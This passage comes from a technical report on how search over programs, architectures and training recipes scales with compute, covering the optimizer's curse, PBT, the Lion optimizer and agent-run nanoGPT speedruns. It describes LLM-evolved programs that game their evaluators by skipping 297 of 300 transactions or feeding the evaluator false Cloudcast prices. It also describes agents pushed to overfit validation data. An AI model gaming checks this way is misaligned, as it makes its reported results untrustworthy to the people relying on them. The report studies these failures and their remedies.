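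Models that are too weak for the task fall below the shared curve, and size alone doesn't determine which ones do. On the Heilbronn problem, Llama reached 0.25 with its best split of 512 calls, while the Qwen3 model of the same size reached 0.67. The experiment included no leading commercial models, so it can't show whether the pattern continues to the sizes that AI companies use. If it does, a better model would produce fewer, better proposals but not necessarily more improvement per unit of compute.

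### Why individual runs stop improving

The smooth formula describes averages. To see what happens inside a run, Xing and colleagues read the programs from ten identical runs per task, each a chain of 512 edits by the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The kind of program a run settled on early mattered most.

In circle packing, programs that place the circles in fixed rows never scored above about 0.89, while those that arrange them with numerical optimisation routines from the SciPy library reach about 1.0. One run found the SciPy approach after 13 rounds, and its score jumped from 0.56 to 0.84. Another spent 437 rounds adjusting rows, and its score would have seemed to have levelled off by round 400, but switching to SciPy then raised it from 0.82 to 0.98.

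The spacing problem showed the opposite pattern. A short program that puts 5 points on an inner circle and 11 on an outer one scores 0.960, while the SciPy programs tended to get stuck on poor arrangements. In round 8, one run adopted a SciPy program that scored 0.675, and none of the run's next 504 edits improved on it. On the Heilbronn problem, one run settled on a program that kept placing points outside the triangle, and 465 of the run's next 466 edits scored zero.

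These runs resemble the stuck populations of 2017. More rounds help a run that has found a good kind of program but do almost nothing for other runs. Running several searches at once raises the chance that one of them starts well, which may be why balancing width and depth helps on the spacing problem.

Xing and colleagues used this idea to divide 512 calls among ten parallel runs. After each call, a program assigned the next one, favouring runs with high scores but still trying the others. On the Heilbronn problem, the best version averaged 0.874, compared with 0.678 for the simple loop and 0.715 when the program chose runs at random. The 0.874 has a standard error of 0.17, so the true advantage could be much smaller. On circle packing, the simple loop already scored 0.9985, which left almost no room for improvement.

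### More runs or longer runs

Oved and colleagues studied the same choice using the model, systems and tasks from their token comparison. From the logs of 40 runs of 200 iterations each, they calculated the expected best score for any smaller number of runs and iterations. The table shows the improvement from one full-length run to 40, which puts a fortyfold increase in budget entirely into width. It omits transaction scheduling because some programs skipped transactions.

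| Task | EvoX | OpenEvolve | AdaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.01% | 0.06% | 1.9% |
| Circle packing | 0.8% | 3.0% | 0.8% |
| Heilbronn | 19% | 16% | 15% |
| Cloudcast | 53% | 14% | 6% |

Returns to extra compute vary widely across these tasks. With forty times the compute, EvoX improved by more than half on Cloudcast but by almost nothing on PRISM. Small percentages can also understate a gain. On circle packing, EvoX improved by only 0.8%, from 2.614 to 2.636, but that brought it level with the best known results.

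The best score often stopped improving well before the runs ended. On PRISM, the best score across 32 EvoX runs reached its final value by iteration 60 of 200. On Cloudcast, AdaEvolve took 83 iterations to reach its final best score, and EvoX took 134. The best way to divide a smaller budget between the number of runs and their length also varied. With a tenth of the proposals on PRISM, EvoX did best with 4 runs of 196 iterations, and OpenEvolve did best with 36 runs of 22. Oved and colleagues found these splits afterwards from complete logs and have no way to predict them for a new task.

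The ranking of the systems can also reverse as the budget grows. On Cloudcast, EvoX comes last with one run and first with forty. On the Heilbronn problem, AdaEvolve leads with one run, but EvoX overtakes it with forty. The best choice of system therefore depends on how many runs the budget allows. However, each forty-run score comes from a single set of forty runs, so one lucky run may have decided some of these reversals.

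### Curves from training real networks

For comparison, Yoshimura, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *LLM as a Tool, Not an Agent*, ran an architecture search with actual model training. They started from a standard image classifier and searched for better ones within limits on model size and on arithmetic per image. They trained each candidate for 200 passes through the data and reported the results after 100 and 500 candidates.

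| Dataset | Starting network | After 100 candidates | After 500 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.97% | 95.08% | 95.31% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.86% | 76.52% | 77.83% |
| ImageNet16-120 | 43.63% | 50.43% | 53.20% |

CIFAR-100 has 100 kinds of object instead of 10, and ImageNet16-120 consists of tiny versions of ImageNet pictures. Across the three datasets, the first 100 candidates removed between 12% and 19% of the errors, and the next 400 removed 5% to 6% of the remaining errors. In the circle-packing example, a single doubling removed a third of the gap. Part of the difference may come from the unknown ceiling on accuracy, since networks this small could never eliminate all errors.

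The comparison is imperfect because the figures for 100 candidates average three searches, while those for 500 appear to come from one. The longer search also drew its parents from the best 25 networks instead of the best 5, so the two settings differ in more than the number of candidates. Training each candidate took 60 to 150 minutes on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet16-120, compared with about one minute for the language model. A 500-candidate search on either image dataset therefore needs 500 to 1,250 hours of training, which helps explain why repeats are rare.

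Some of the improvement came from a wider search space. The best network in an older benchmark, which has a fixed search space and the same size limits, reaches 73.51% accuracy on CIFAR-100. After 500 candidates in that space, aging evolution averaged 71.84% and random search averaged 71.04%. The new search, in its wider space, averaged 76.52% after 100 candidates.

Yoshimura and colleagues also tested how much freedom to give the language model. Their system stores a network as a tree, with the whole network at the top, its modules below and settings such as filter sizes at the ends. An algorithm chooses the type of edit: changing a setting, swapping a module, inserting or deleting one, building a new one from existing parts, or repeating a type of edit that worked before. It often also chooses where to make the edit, and the language model fills in the details.

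They compared this with freer methods on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet categories, using 100 candidates that each trained for one pass over the data. The starting network scored 24.2%. The best result was 28.6% when the language model rewrote the network's code freely and 28.9% when it rewrote a configuration file, though the configuration-file search stagnated early. Accuracy reached 33.4% with tree edits that the language model planned itself, and 40.8% with the full system. Leaving fewer choices to the language model made progress slower at first but let it continue for longer. The full system also did better with longer training, reaching 81.7% after 100 passes per candidate, compared with 75.0% for free code rewriting.

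The researchers attribute this to language models repeatedly proposing familiar designs. In one test that allowed only module swaps, choosing both the place and the replacement at random gave 35.6%. Letting the language model make both choices, with eight random modules to pick from, gave 30.0%. A larger language model didn't help either. The full system reached 41.3% with a 4-billion-parameter model and 40.0% with a 32-billion-parameter model.

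Yoshimura and colleagues acknowledge that these searches are noisy, so differences of a point or two mean little. The 12-point lead over free code is more convincing, but the tree edits account for only part of it. The full system could also draw on about 1,400 modules from public software libraries. With only basic modules and those of the starting network, it reached 33.2%. Much of its later progress therefore depended on modules that people had already designed.

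## How larger searches magnify errors in the score

A best-so-far curve plots measured scores, and every measured score contains some error. A network's validation accuracy depends partly on which examples are in the validation set and partly on chance during training. A search picks the candidate with the highest score, which probably has an error in its favor, whereas errors would cancel out on average if the winner were picked at random. The more candidates the search tests, the larger the winner's error tends to be, so some of the measured gain from extra compute may not be real.

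### The optimizer's curse

When a search keeps the candidate with the best of many noisy scores, that score overstates the candidate's true quality on average, even if no single measurement is biased. James Smith and Robert Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) relates the curse to overfitting, in which a model does better on the data used to fit it than on new data.

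Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 90%, and the measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. A search can gain nothing, because no candidate is better than another. Yet the highest of 100 independent scores will average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, or about 91.25%. The highest of 1,000 will average about 91.6%. If either winner is tested again, its expected score is 90%.

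Real candidates differ in quality, so a high score is partly luck and partly merit. If true quality also follows a normal curve, the real share of the winner's apparent gain is, on average,

real share = τ² / (τ² + σ²),

where τ is the standard deviation of true quality among the candidates and σ is that of the errors. The table compares the first example with one in which both are 0.5 points, so that half the apparent gain is real.

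| Candidates | Apparent gain, equal quality | Real gain, equal quality | Apparent gain, varying quality | Real gain, varying quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.77 | 0 | 1.09 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 1.25 | 0 | 1.77 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 1.62 | 0 | 2.29 | 1.15 |
| 10,000 | 1.93 | 0 | 2.72 | 1.36 |

When candidates vary in quality, selection finds better ones, but noise makes it much less efficient. With exact scores, the best of 100 candidates would be 1.25 points better than the average. With these noisy scores, a search needs about 3,000 candidates to find one that is really that good.

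The share of the apparent gain that is real can also fall during a search, as the population fills with near-copies. If the standard deviation of true quality drops to 0.1 points and the errors stay the same, only 4% of the apparent gain is real. The best of 1,000 candidates then appears 1.65 points better than the average but is only 0.06 points better. A best-so-far curve can therefore keep rising after real progress has almost stopped.

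The variation that Yang and colleagues measured among neural architectures in the DARTS space suggests that roughly a quarter of the winner's apparent advantage comes from its random seed. This estimate assumes that differences between architectures and differences between seeds are both normally distributed.

False gains are much larger when the test is small. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) measured them for two systems that search for better instructions to give a language model. To simulate candidates with no true improvement, the researchers took the problem-by-problem differences in score between each selected set of instructions and the original, subtracted the average improvement, and flipped the signs at random. They kept the best of several simulated candidates and repeated the simulation 20,000 times. The median false gain was 6.2 points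 with 20 candidates and 50 mathematics problems, and 1.9 points with 3 candidates and 100 problems.

A rough upper estimate of the false gain is σ√(2 ln k / n), where k is the number of candidates, n is the number of problems and σ is the standard deviation of the difference on a single problem. Random error therefore grows slowly with the size of the search. Going from 20 candidates to 400 raises the estimate by about 41%, and doubling the number of problems cancels the increase.

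### Agent designs that won by luck

The agent-design experiment by Gideoni and colleagues shows how a small test can mislead. Each design was a program that could call a language model up to ten times to answer a question. The searches scored a design by running it three times on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The researchers then tested the winning designs on the 2025 questions.

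The winning designs' accuracy fell by more than 10% from the 2024 test to the 2025 test. Accuracy fell by about 5% for a majority vote, a simple hand-made design that asks the model the same question five or ten times and returns the most common answer. Nobody had selected the majority vote for its 2024 score, so its fall probably reflects harder questions in 2025. The extra fall of the winning designs looks like the optimizer's curse. When the researchers ran them ten times on the same 2024 questions, the winning designs scored lower than they had during the search. On the 2025 questions, every design from an automated search did worse than the majority vote.

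Even with ten runs per question, the standard deviation of a design's accuracy was more than one point. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing it to 0.5 points would take about 60 runs per question and cost more than 20 times the usual amount. By the same reasoning, three runs leave a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. The highest-scoring of 100 equally good designs would then score about 5.6 points above its true accuracy.

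They propose a staged evaluation, like that of EcoNAS, that requires fewer answers. Only the promising designs go on to a larger test of at least 300 questions, counting repeats, and the search then keeps the design with the highest probability of beating all the others. For example, testing 100 designs on 90 questions each and the best ten on another 300 each would take 12,000 answers, while running all 100 designs 60 times on the 30 questions would take 180,000.

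With staged evaluation, repeated sampling chose a design that did about as well on the 2025 questions as a majority vote of ten. More reliable scores led to a better choice, but the search still found nothing better than a simple design that was already known.

### Programs that left out most of the work

Random errors change from one evaluation to the next, but a flaw in the evaluator can reward the same bad program every time. Oved and colleagues found such a flaw in the transaction-scheduling task when they ran each system 40 times to study how the number and length of runs affect results. A program must order 300 transactions, in three batches of 100, so that they finish as quickly as possible. The evaluator checked each schedule for duplicates but not for missing transactions.

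AdaEvolve's best program scheduled one transaction per batch, left out 297 of the 300, and scored 21,277. OpenEvolve's best program left out about 45 and scored 4,973. EvoX's best program scheduled all 300 and scored 4,386.

Two of AdaEvolve's 40 runs produced a program that skipped nearly everything. A researcher picking one of those runs at random would have had a 5% chance of seeing such a program, or about 15% with three runs. The two runs also distorted AdaEvolve's average, which was 4,766 per run, ahead of EvoX at 4,255 and OpenEvolve at 4,229. If both faulty runs scored about 21,000, the other 38 averaged only about 3,900, which would put AdaEvolve last of the three.

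Selection spread the flaw because the faulty programs scored highest and so became parents. In their later paper on token costs, Oved and colleagues report that the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs in the worst run all used the same trick. More than a third of that run's candidates scored at the same level.

For that paper, the researchers reran the programs and counted the transactions each one scheduled. After this check, at equal token cost, AdaEvolve's fivefold advantage over repeated sampling nearly disappeared and OpenEvolve's fell from 14% to 2%. EvoX's stayed at 4% because all its winning programs scheduled every transaction.

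How often such programs win depends on the evaluator and the language model. In circle packing and the Heilbronn problem, the evaluators check the finished arrangement, and the audit found no faulty winners in 240 runs. When the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-5 mini, they found none in transaction scheduling either.

### What the remedies cost

Repeated evaluation reduces random error but leaves less compute for new candidates. In the earlier example, where quality and error both have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, testing 100 candidates four times each yields a winner whose true quality is 1.12 points above average. Testing 400 candidates once each uses the same compute and yields a winner 1.05 points above average. The measured score overstates the first winner's quality by 0.28 points and the second's by 1.05. Repeating every test makes the winner's score much more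 accurate but finds only a slightly better candidate. Staged evaluation can improve both the score and the choice of candidate because it repeats only the tests that affect the final choice.

Re-running programs can also take little compute. Oved and colleagues re-ran a program only if it would otherwise have become the best so far, which took about six re-runs for every 200 candidates. They suggest recording how much of the task each program completes during the search, which would make the re-runs unnecessary. But an auditor has to know what to check. In the Cloudcast task, some programs gave the evaluator false prices for sending data, and re-running them produced the same false score. The researchers exposed these programs by comparing their prices with those in the original network, which cut EvoX's advantage over repeated sampling from 8% to 5%.

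Held-out tests take labelled data away from training. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes an evolutionary system from Meta that writes programs for data-science contests. In many earlier systems, each agent chose its own validation examples and reported its own score, so one program could beat another because of an easier test or a bug. AIRA2 uses one fixed split for all candidates, with 80% of the labelled data for training, 10% for scoring during the search and 10% for choosing the final program. The agents see their scores but never the answers to the scoring examples.

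With this fixed scoring, AIRA2's average percentile rank among human competitors rose from 71.8 after 24 hours to 76.0 after 72. With self-reported scores, it went from 56.8 to 56.3, so tripling the search time gained nothing. (In the paper's text, the advantage of fixed scoring is slightly smaller than these figures imply, at 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72.) The improvement came even though the agents had 20% less training data.

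Choosing the final program on the last 10% of the data worked hardly any better than choosing it on the examples that had guided the search. Most of the benefit therefore came from scoring every candidate the same way rather than from keeping extra data untouched. Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noise had caused the earlier stagnation, though they expect true overfitting could still become a problem with more compute.

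### Overfitting in searches for recipes and architectures

In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed public records of searches for better training settings. They looked for overtuning, which occurs when a search replaces its current best setting with one that has a higher validation score but does worse on separate test data. Among the runs that had noticeably improved test performance at some point, about 60% showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final setting did worse on test data than the first one tried. Overtuning occurred mostly with small datasets and hardly appeared in three collections of neural-network experiments.

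Longer searches raised the odds of overtuning, but only up to a point. For runs of 500 trials on small datasets, the researchers' statistical model implies that the odds peaked at about 2.4 times their starting level after roughly three quarters of the run. Cross-validation, which trains and tests each candidate on several splits of the data, lowered the odds by about 25% with five trainings per candidate instead of one, and by about 38% with 25. Schneider and colleagues also cite a study in which reserving a separate dataset for the final choice made the results worse, because it left less data for the search.

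Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, found little overfitting when language-model agents searched for ways to train models. The agents worked on eight datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a collection of English text, for up to several hundred rounds, and their validation scores stayed close to their scores on hidden test data. Large gaps appeared only when the researchers gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximise the score by any means, often with smaller or mislabelled datasets. Under those conditions, the validation result was more than 10% better than the test result at 38 of 102 checkpoints.

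Bertran and colleagues argue that ordinary searches overfit so little because successful recipes are simple. They gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of the winning recipe in at most 32 tokens. In 38 of 41 cases, the fresh agent's model matched the original or came within 5% of it. A description that short can hold little information about particular validation examples. They also tested a remedy that adds almost no overhead, in which the agent learns only whether its new model beat the best so far. On all eight datasets, agents with this limited feedback did at least as well as agents that saw the full score.

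These searches were much smaller than an architecture search that trains 20,000 networks. *Efficient hyperparameter optimization by way of PAC-Bayes bound minimization* (2020) warns that architecture search is prone to validation overfitting because it makes so many choices with the same data. Some researchers take precautions. Real and colleagues hid test accuracy and retrained their finalists for longer, and EcoNAS tests its candidates in stages. Training each promising candidate from several seeds would guard better against lucky results, but it would multiply the most compute-intensive part of the search.

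An architecture's accuracy on test data that the search never used is an unbiased estimate, provided that researchers don't also use it to choose among several finalists. The validation scores on a best-so-far curve are biased because the search uses them to select architectures. A curve of test accuracy therefore shows more reliably how much each increase in compute has gained.

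## Searching for training recipes

A training recipe can affect accuracy more than the choice of architecture, as Yang and colleagues found with image classifiers. But the benefit of a good recipe may appear only late in training, so a worse recipe can look better in a short run. Researchers avoid a full training run for every candidate recipe in several ways, and each affects which recipes the search finds.

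### Population based training

Most searches train a candidate, score it and start again with another. In *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017) combined search and training in one process. Their method, PBT, adjusts hyperparameters, which are settings, such as the learning rate, that training itself does not change.

1. Start N networks with different random weights and settings, and train them in parallel.
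2. After a set number of training steps, score each network, for example by validation accuracy.
3. If a network is in the bottom 20%, replace its weights and settings with those of a network drawn at random from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied setting by either 0.8 or 1.2, at random.
5. Continue training from the copied weights, and return to step 2 until training ends. Then keep the best network.

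The networks that do well at the end have usually trained under several settings. For example, one network might train at a learning rate of 0.001, its copy at 0.0008, and a copy of that copy at 0.00064. This sequence of learning rates is the last network's schedule. Training every possible schedule from scratch would be infeasible, because even three options at each of 200 checkpoints give about 10^95 schedules.

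To check whether the schedule mattered, Jaderberg and colleagues trained agents with the settings fixed from the start at the values PBT had reached by the end of training. In a set of three-dimensional game levels, these agents did worse than those trained with PBT. Copying both the weights and the settings also worked better than copying only one of them.

Training N networks with PBT uses about N times the compute of a single training run but takes little longer, because the networks train at the same time. A random search over N settings uses the same amount of compute, so it is a natural baseline. The first three rows of the table compare PBT with random search, and the last two compare it with hand-designed schedules.

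| Task | Networks | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Lab game levels, % of human score | 40 | 93 | 106 |
| Atari games, % of human score | 80 | 147 | 181 |
| StarCraft II mini-games, % of human score | 30 | 36 | 39 |
| English–German translation, BLEU | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
| Image generation, Inception score | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

PBT probably helps game-playing agents most because the best settings change as an agent learns, and because copying spreads one agent's lucky discoveries to the others. The gain was smaller in translation. PBT raised BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches human ones, by 0.52 on the validation text that guided the copying but by only 0.35 on the test text. The learning-rate schedule it found closely resembled the one people had already designed.

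Jaderberg and colleagues also varied the population size on Atari games. With 10 networks or fewer, results varied widely and were sometimes poor. Populations of 20 to 40 were enough for consistent gains, and larger ones tended to do better, but with diminishing returns. Compute grows in proportion to the population, so going from 40 networks to 80 doubles the compute for what may be a small improvement.

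PBT's main weakness is that it copies whichever networks score best now. Lowering the learning rate often improves a network's score quickly, because the weights stop jumping around, but it also slows further learning. PBT can therefore discard a network that would have ended up better in favor of one whose learning rate dropped too early. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) reports that, as a result, PBT's networks perform worse than those trained with a good hand-tuned schedule. In the 2017 translation experiment, PBT did better than the hand-tuned schedule, but the network was small and the batch size was reduced, so that schedule may not have been ideal.

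### How evolution found the Lion optimizer

PBT adjusts numbers in a recipe that people wrote. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) searched for a new rule for updating the weights. Each candidate was a short program that received the weights, the learning rate and the gradient, which measures how the error changes with each weight. The program could store two extra sets of numbers between steps and choose from 45 mathematical functions. A mutation inserted a line, deleted a line or changed one of a line's inputs.

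Good programs are extremely rare in this space. The best of more than two million random programs was much worse than AdamW, the standard optimizer. Chen and colleagues therefore filled the initial population with copies of AdamW and ran aging evolution with 1,000 programs, choosing the better of two as each parent. This beat both random search and a search that could change only the constants in AdamW, even though each of those had four times the compute. The constants-only search also started from AdamW, so the head start alone can't explain the gain.

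Testing a program meant training a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU V2 chip. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but trained models with only 20,000 to 30,000 of them, because about nine in ten performed the same calculation as an earlier program and could reuse its score. A search used 100 chips for about three days. When fitness levelled off, the researchers restarted from the best program found so far, and it rose further. The whole process took about 3,000 chip-days.

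Some programs improved on the small models while getting worse on models that took about 500 times as much compute to train. This began after 15% of the run in one search and after 90% in another. Across 50 searches, the ones where it began later tended to find programs that worked better on large models. To filter out programs that didn't work well on larger models, Chen and colleagues tested promising programs on a task ten times as large as the search's. Those that beat the baseline were then tested on a task a hundred times as large. The final uses were more than 10,000 times as large as the search's tests.

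They then simplified the winning program, partly by hand, and named the result Lion. At each step it calculates

c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g,

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw),

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g,

where g is the gradient, m is a running average of past gradients, w is the weights, η is the learning rate and λ controls a steady shrinking of the weights. By default, β₁ is 0.9 and β₂ is 0.99. The sign function keeps only the direction of c, so, apart from the shrinking, a weight with c = 0.001 moves as far as one with c = 5. AdamW scales each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients and has to store a second running average to do so. Lion needs only one, which saves memory.

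Lion's advantage depended heavily on the task. For one image classifier, it raised ImageNet accuracy from 75.48% to 77.44%, but only from 80.12% to 80.77% when training used heavily altered images. In another comparison, a model trained with Lion matched a larger one trained with AdamW, using a third to a fifth of the compute. Lion trained language models up to twice as fast on two small datasets. On a dataset of 1.6 trillion tokens, however, models with 1.1 to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text no better when trained with Lion than with Adafactor, an established alternative, although they scored slightly higher on language tasks.

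If Lion halved the compute for a training run of 6,000 TPU V2 days, that run alone would save as much compute as the search used. If Lion saves nothing on the largest language models, the savings have to come from other models. Chen and colleagues say they tuned every optimizer well for each task, but they also developed Lion and chose the tasks, so an independent benchmark with equal tuning would be better evidence. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) notes that the sign function can prevent some models from converging.

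*Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) gives some support to Lion's central idea. It describes a separate evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, while keeping parts of Adam. The search tested candidates on runs of only 500 steps, and its winner reacts faster to recent gradients than Adam does, which may suit short runs better than long ones.

### Hundreds of five-minute experiments

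Coding agents can now edit a whole training program, including its architecture, optimizer and schedule. In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published autoresearch, in which an agent changes the code for a small language model, trains it for five minutes and keeps the change if the model predicts text better. The agent works from one current version, so the search follows a single chain of edits rather than a population.

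According to Fortune (2026), Karpathy's agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, a success rate of about 3%. Together, they made a larger model train 11% faster. Garry's List reproduced a progress chart with 15 improvements from 83 experiments, or 18%. The lower rate in the longer run is consistent with the easy improvements coming first, but the runs may have started from different code or counted improvements differently.

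adlrocha, in *Auto-research*, describes a session of ten and a half hours that reduced the model's prediction error by 2.82%. Its largest gain came from halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each update. Smaller batches allow more updates in five minutes, so the time limit may have favoured this change. The speedup on the larger model is better evidence because it came from outside the search's own test. It cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. A further set of changes brought it to 1.65 hours, according to Apidog, a software company. The first reduction was 11% and the second about 8%, but two steps are too few to establish a trend.

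Experiments at this scale are easy to run in parallel. SkyPilot, which makes software for managing computing jobs, gave an autoresearch agent 16 GPUs. The agent completed about 90 experiments an hour, compared with 10 on one GPU. It submitted 910 experiments in eight hours, and about 700 gave valid results.

### Agents in the nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a better test of returns because people compete on the same task. Since 2024, participants have tried to train a small GPT-2-style model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible. In April, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, traced the total 31-fold speedup to three sources. Imported ideas contributed a factor of 6.7, adapted ideas 3.0, and new ideas 1.6. The new ideas include Muon, an optimizer that has since been used to train much larger models and is the starting point for most entries in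 the speedrun's optimizer contest.

In that contest, participants may change the optimizer, its settings, the schedule and the initial weights, and the entry that needs the fewest training steps wins. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that two agents, Claude Code and Codex, made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The runs took 14,000 hours on H200 GPUs, or about 1.4 hours each. The agents' best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry at the time.

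Claude Code's best result fell from 3,100 steps in the first session to 3,040 in the second and 2,930 in the third. The larger drop came after the human record had overtaken both agents, which gave the agents new ideas to build on. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. The record was also partly the work of the company's staff, who intervened about 100 times, mostly to check progress but sometimes to enforce the rules or restart an agent.

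In August 2026, Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* removed the agents' internet access. The company made 153 runs with 18 language models, each on eight H200 GPUs. To count as a record, a recipe had to reach the target on average over eight training runs with fixed random seeds, by a margin that luck alone would produce about once in a thousand attempts. Agents started from a recipe that took 3,290 steps, and the latest human claim was 2,600 steps. The table gives the best run for five of the models.

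| Model | Steps after one day | Final steps | Days | Steps saved on day one | Steps saved per day afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 8.7 | 280 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 2.9 | 245 | 66 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 3.6 | 165 | 75 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 3.0 | 110 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 6.1 | 130 | 23 |

All five runs kept improving after the first day, but more slowly. Between day 1 and day 8.7, Fable 5's budget doubled about three times, and each doubling saved about 90 steps on average. One late gain of 31 steps came from testing pairs of changes that made the recipe worse individually but better together. The populations that got stuck in 2017 had escaped in much the same way, through several mutations at once.

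The better models made more progress with the same resources. Opus 5 saved about 100 more steps than Opus 4.8 in roughly the same time, and Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether Prime Intellect compared the models by time, experiments or output tokens. This supports the claim that stronger language models make search more productive, here in a task that trains a real but small network. The exact differences are less reliable, because two runs of the same model differed by about 54 steps after a day, and the company usually continued only the best of three or more runs.

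Prime Intellect found that almost all the models discovered similar ideas, and that the best ones did better because they tested those ideas more carefully. They repeated experiments with borderline results, retried ideas that had failed under an earlier recipe and removed parts that no longer helped. No run produced a fundamentally new method. This may not have limited the agents much, since most human progress on the speedrun also came from existing ideas. But a third of the human records between January 2025 and March 2026 depended on newly invented ones, so recombining existing ideas may become less productive.

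### When people become the better investment

A search can keep improving its results and still be a poor use of money. In July, METR (2026) proposed measuring an agent by its expenditure horizon, the budget with which people would make as much progress as the agent. The agent is the better investment only below that budget.

METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of labour, for each 1% cut in the speedrun's training time. It then started six agents from the March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. After more than $10,000 of spending, the agents' horizons were between zero and $3,000. At METR's estimate of human costs, an agent with a $3,000 horizon had cut training time by about 1.2% when people caught up.

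METR explains this with an analogy to apple-picking. An agent that can find only some kinds of improvement finds those quickly and then has little left to find, so running it again won't double the gain. Two older models, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, did not improve the recipe. Their best scores rose during the search, but the gains disappeared when METR retested the final recipes. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made real improvements, but only about 70% of these met the standard for inclusion in the speedrun.

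Human progress on the speedrun, by contrast, shows little sign of slowing. The average percentage gain per accepted contribution has held steady since January 2025, and so has METR's estimate of the effort behind each one. METR found this surprising, and its effort estimate relies on two interviews and a language model's judgments. If the estimate is right, the agents' returns on this task diminished because of their own limits, not because there were too few improvements left to find.

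Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. At 80%, even a free language model would cut the total cost by only a fifth. METR thinks a better setup could make the experiments less wasteful, but doubts this would raise the largest speedup the agents achieved.

### Four rounds on a 30-billion-parameter model

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a search at Amazon for recipes to post-train a model with 30 billion parameters, compared with 124 million in the speedrun's model. Post-training improves a language model's abilities after it has learned from a large body of text. The goal was a high score in a logic puzzle competition run by NVIDIA.

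In each round, eight agents started from the same code and data, which people had prepared. One reran the standard recipe to measure noise, while the other seven each explored a different kind of change, such as the data mixture or the schedule. Another agent then used the results to write the plan for the next round, including the current best settings and a list of dead ends. Only this plan carried over, so no agent continued from another's trained model.

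| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score | Leaderboard gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 | – |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.01 |

The final model ranked eighth of about 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026, when the best human entry scored 0.87. The gain per round appears to halve, but the scores have only two decimals, so a gain of 0.01 could be close to zero or close to 0.02. By round 2, differences between random seeds were large enough to hide small improvements.

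In round 3, the agents raised the internal score by improving the model's results on equation puzzles from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82, but the leaderboard score barely moved. The system then changed its plan to allow a lower internal score if the leaderboard score improved. Shi and colleagues regard this as a discovery about how to search, but they had already instructed the system to trust the leaderboard and to watch for a gap between the two scores. Because the search used the leaderboard to choose its direction, the final score of 0.86 may be slightly too high.

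Rerunning the standard recipe controls for noise but doesn't test the value of successive rounds. Testing that would have required comparing the result with about 28 independent recipes, and the researchers ran only one campaign. They don't report the resources each round used, and they describe a single trial as taking anywhere from hours or days to several weeks. They have also run the system on models with 120 and 550 billion parameters, but had no human results to compare with.

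### Why slow tests mean fewer generations

These searches differ enormously in how much compute one test takes.

| Search | One test | Number of tests | Successive rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| PBT for translation | 2,000 training steps on one GPU | up to 6,400 | up to 200 |
| One Lion search | up to 20 minutes on one TPU V2 chip | 20,000–30,000 | 200–300 generations |
| Autoresearch | 5 minutes of training | 700 | up to 700 |
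| Prime Intellect, May 2026 | 1.4 H200-hours on average | about 10,000 | not reported |
| A-Evolve-Training | hours to weeks on several H200s | 32 agent sessions | 4 |

A fixed amount of compute allows fewer tests as each test requires more of it. Scoring 25,000 candidates, as in one Lion search, would take a single GPU 68 years if each needed a day. More GPUs can shorten that by running tests in parallel, but they can't speed up a sequence in which each test depends on the one before. In eight weeks, a search can run about 16,000 five-minute tests in a row, 56 one-day tests, or four two-week tests. Extra hardware therefore mostly lets a search of large models test more candidates at once rather than run more tests in sequence.

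*How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) left symbolic search out of its experiments partly because of this problem. A Lion-style search needs about 30,000 tests, and in reinforcement learning each test usually requires a compute-intensive simulation. Noise makes the problem worse because promising recipes need repeated runs. Running each one eight times, as Prime Intellect did for its records, is practical for a small model but would use up most of the available compute for a 30-billion-parameter one.

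Population-based training (PBT) tests settings during a training run that has to happen anyway, but it can judge them only by their short-term effect. Short proxy runs allow many generations but have a similar bias toward short-term gains, which is why the search that found the Lion optimizer needed larger tests.

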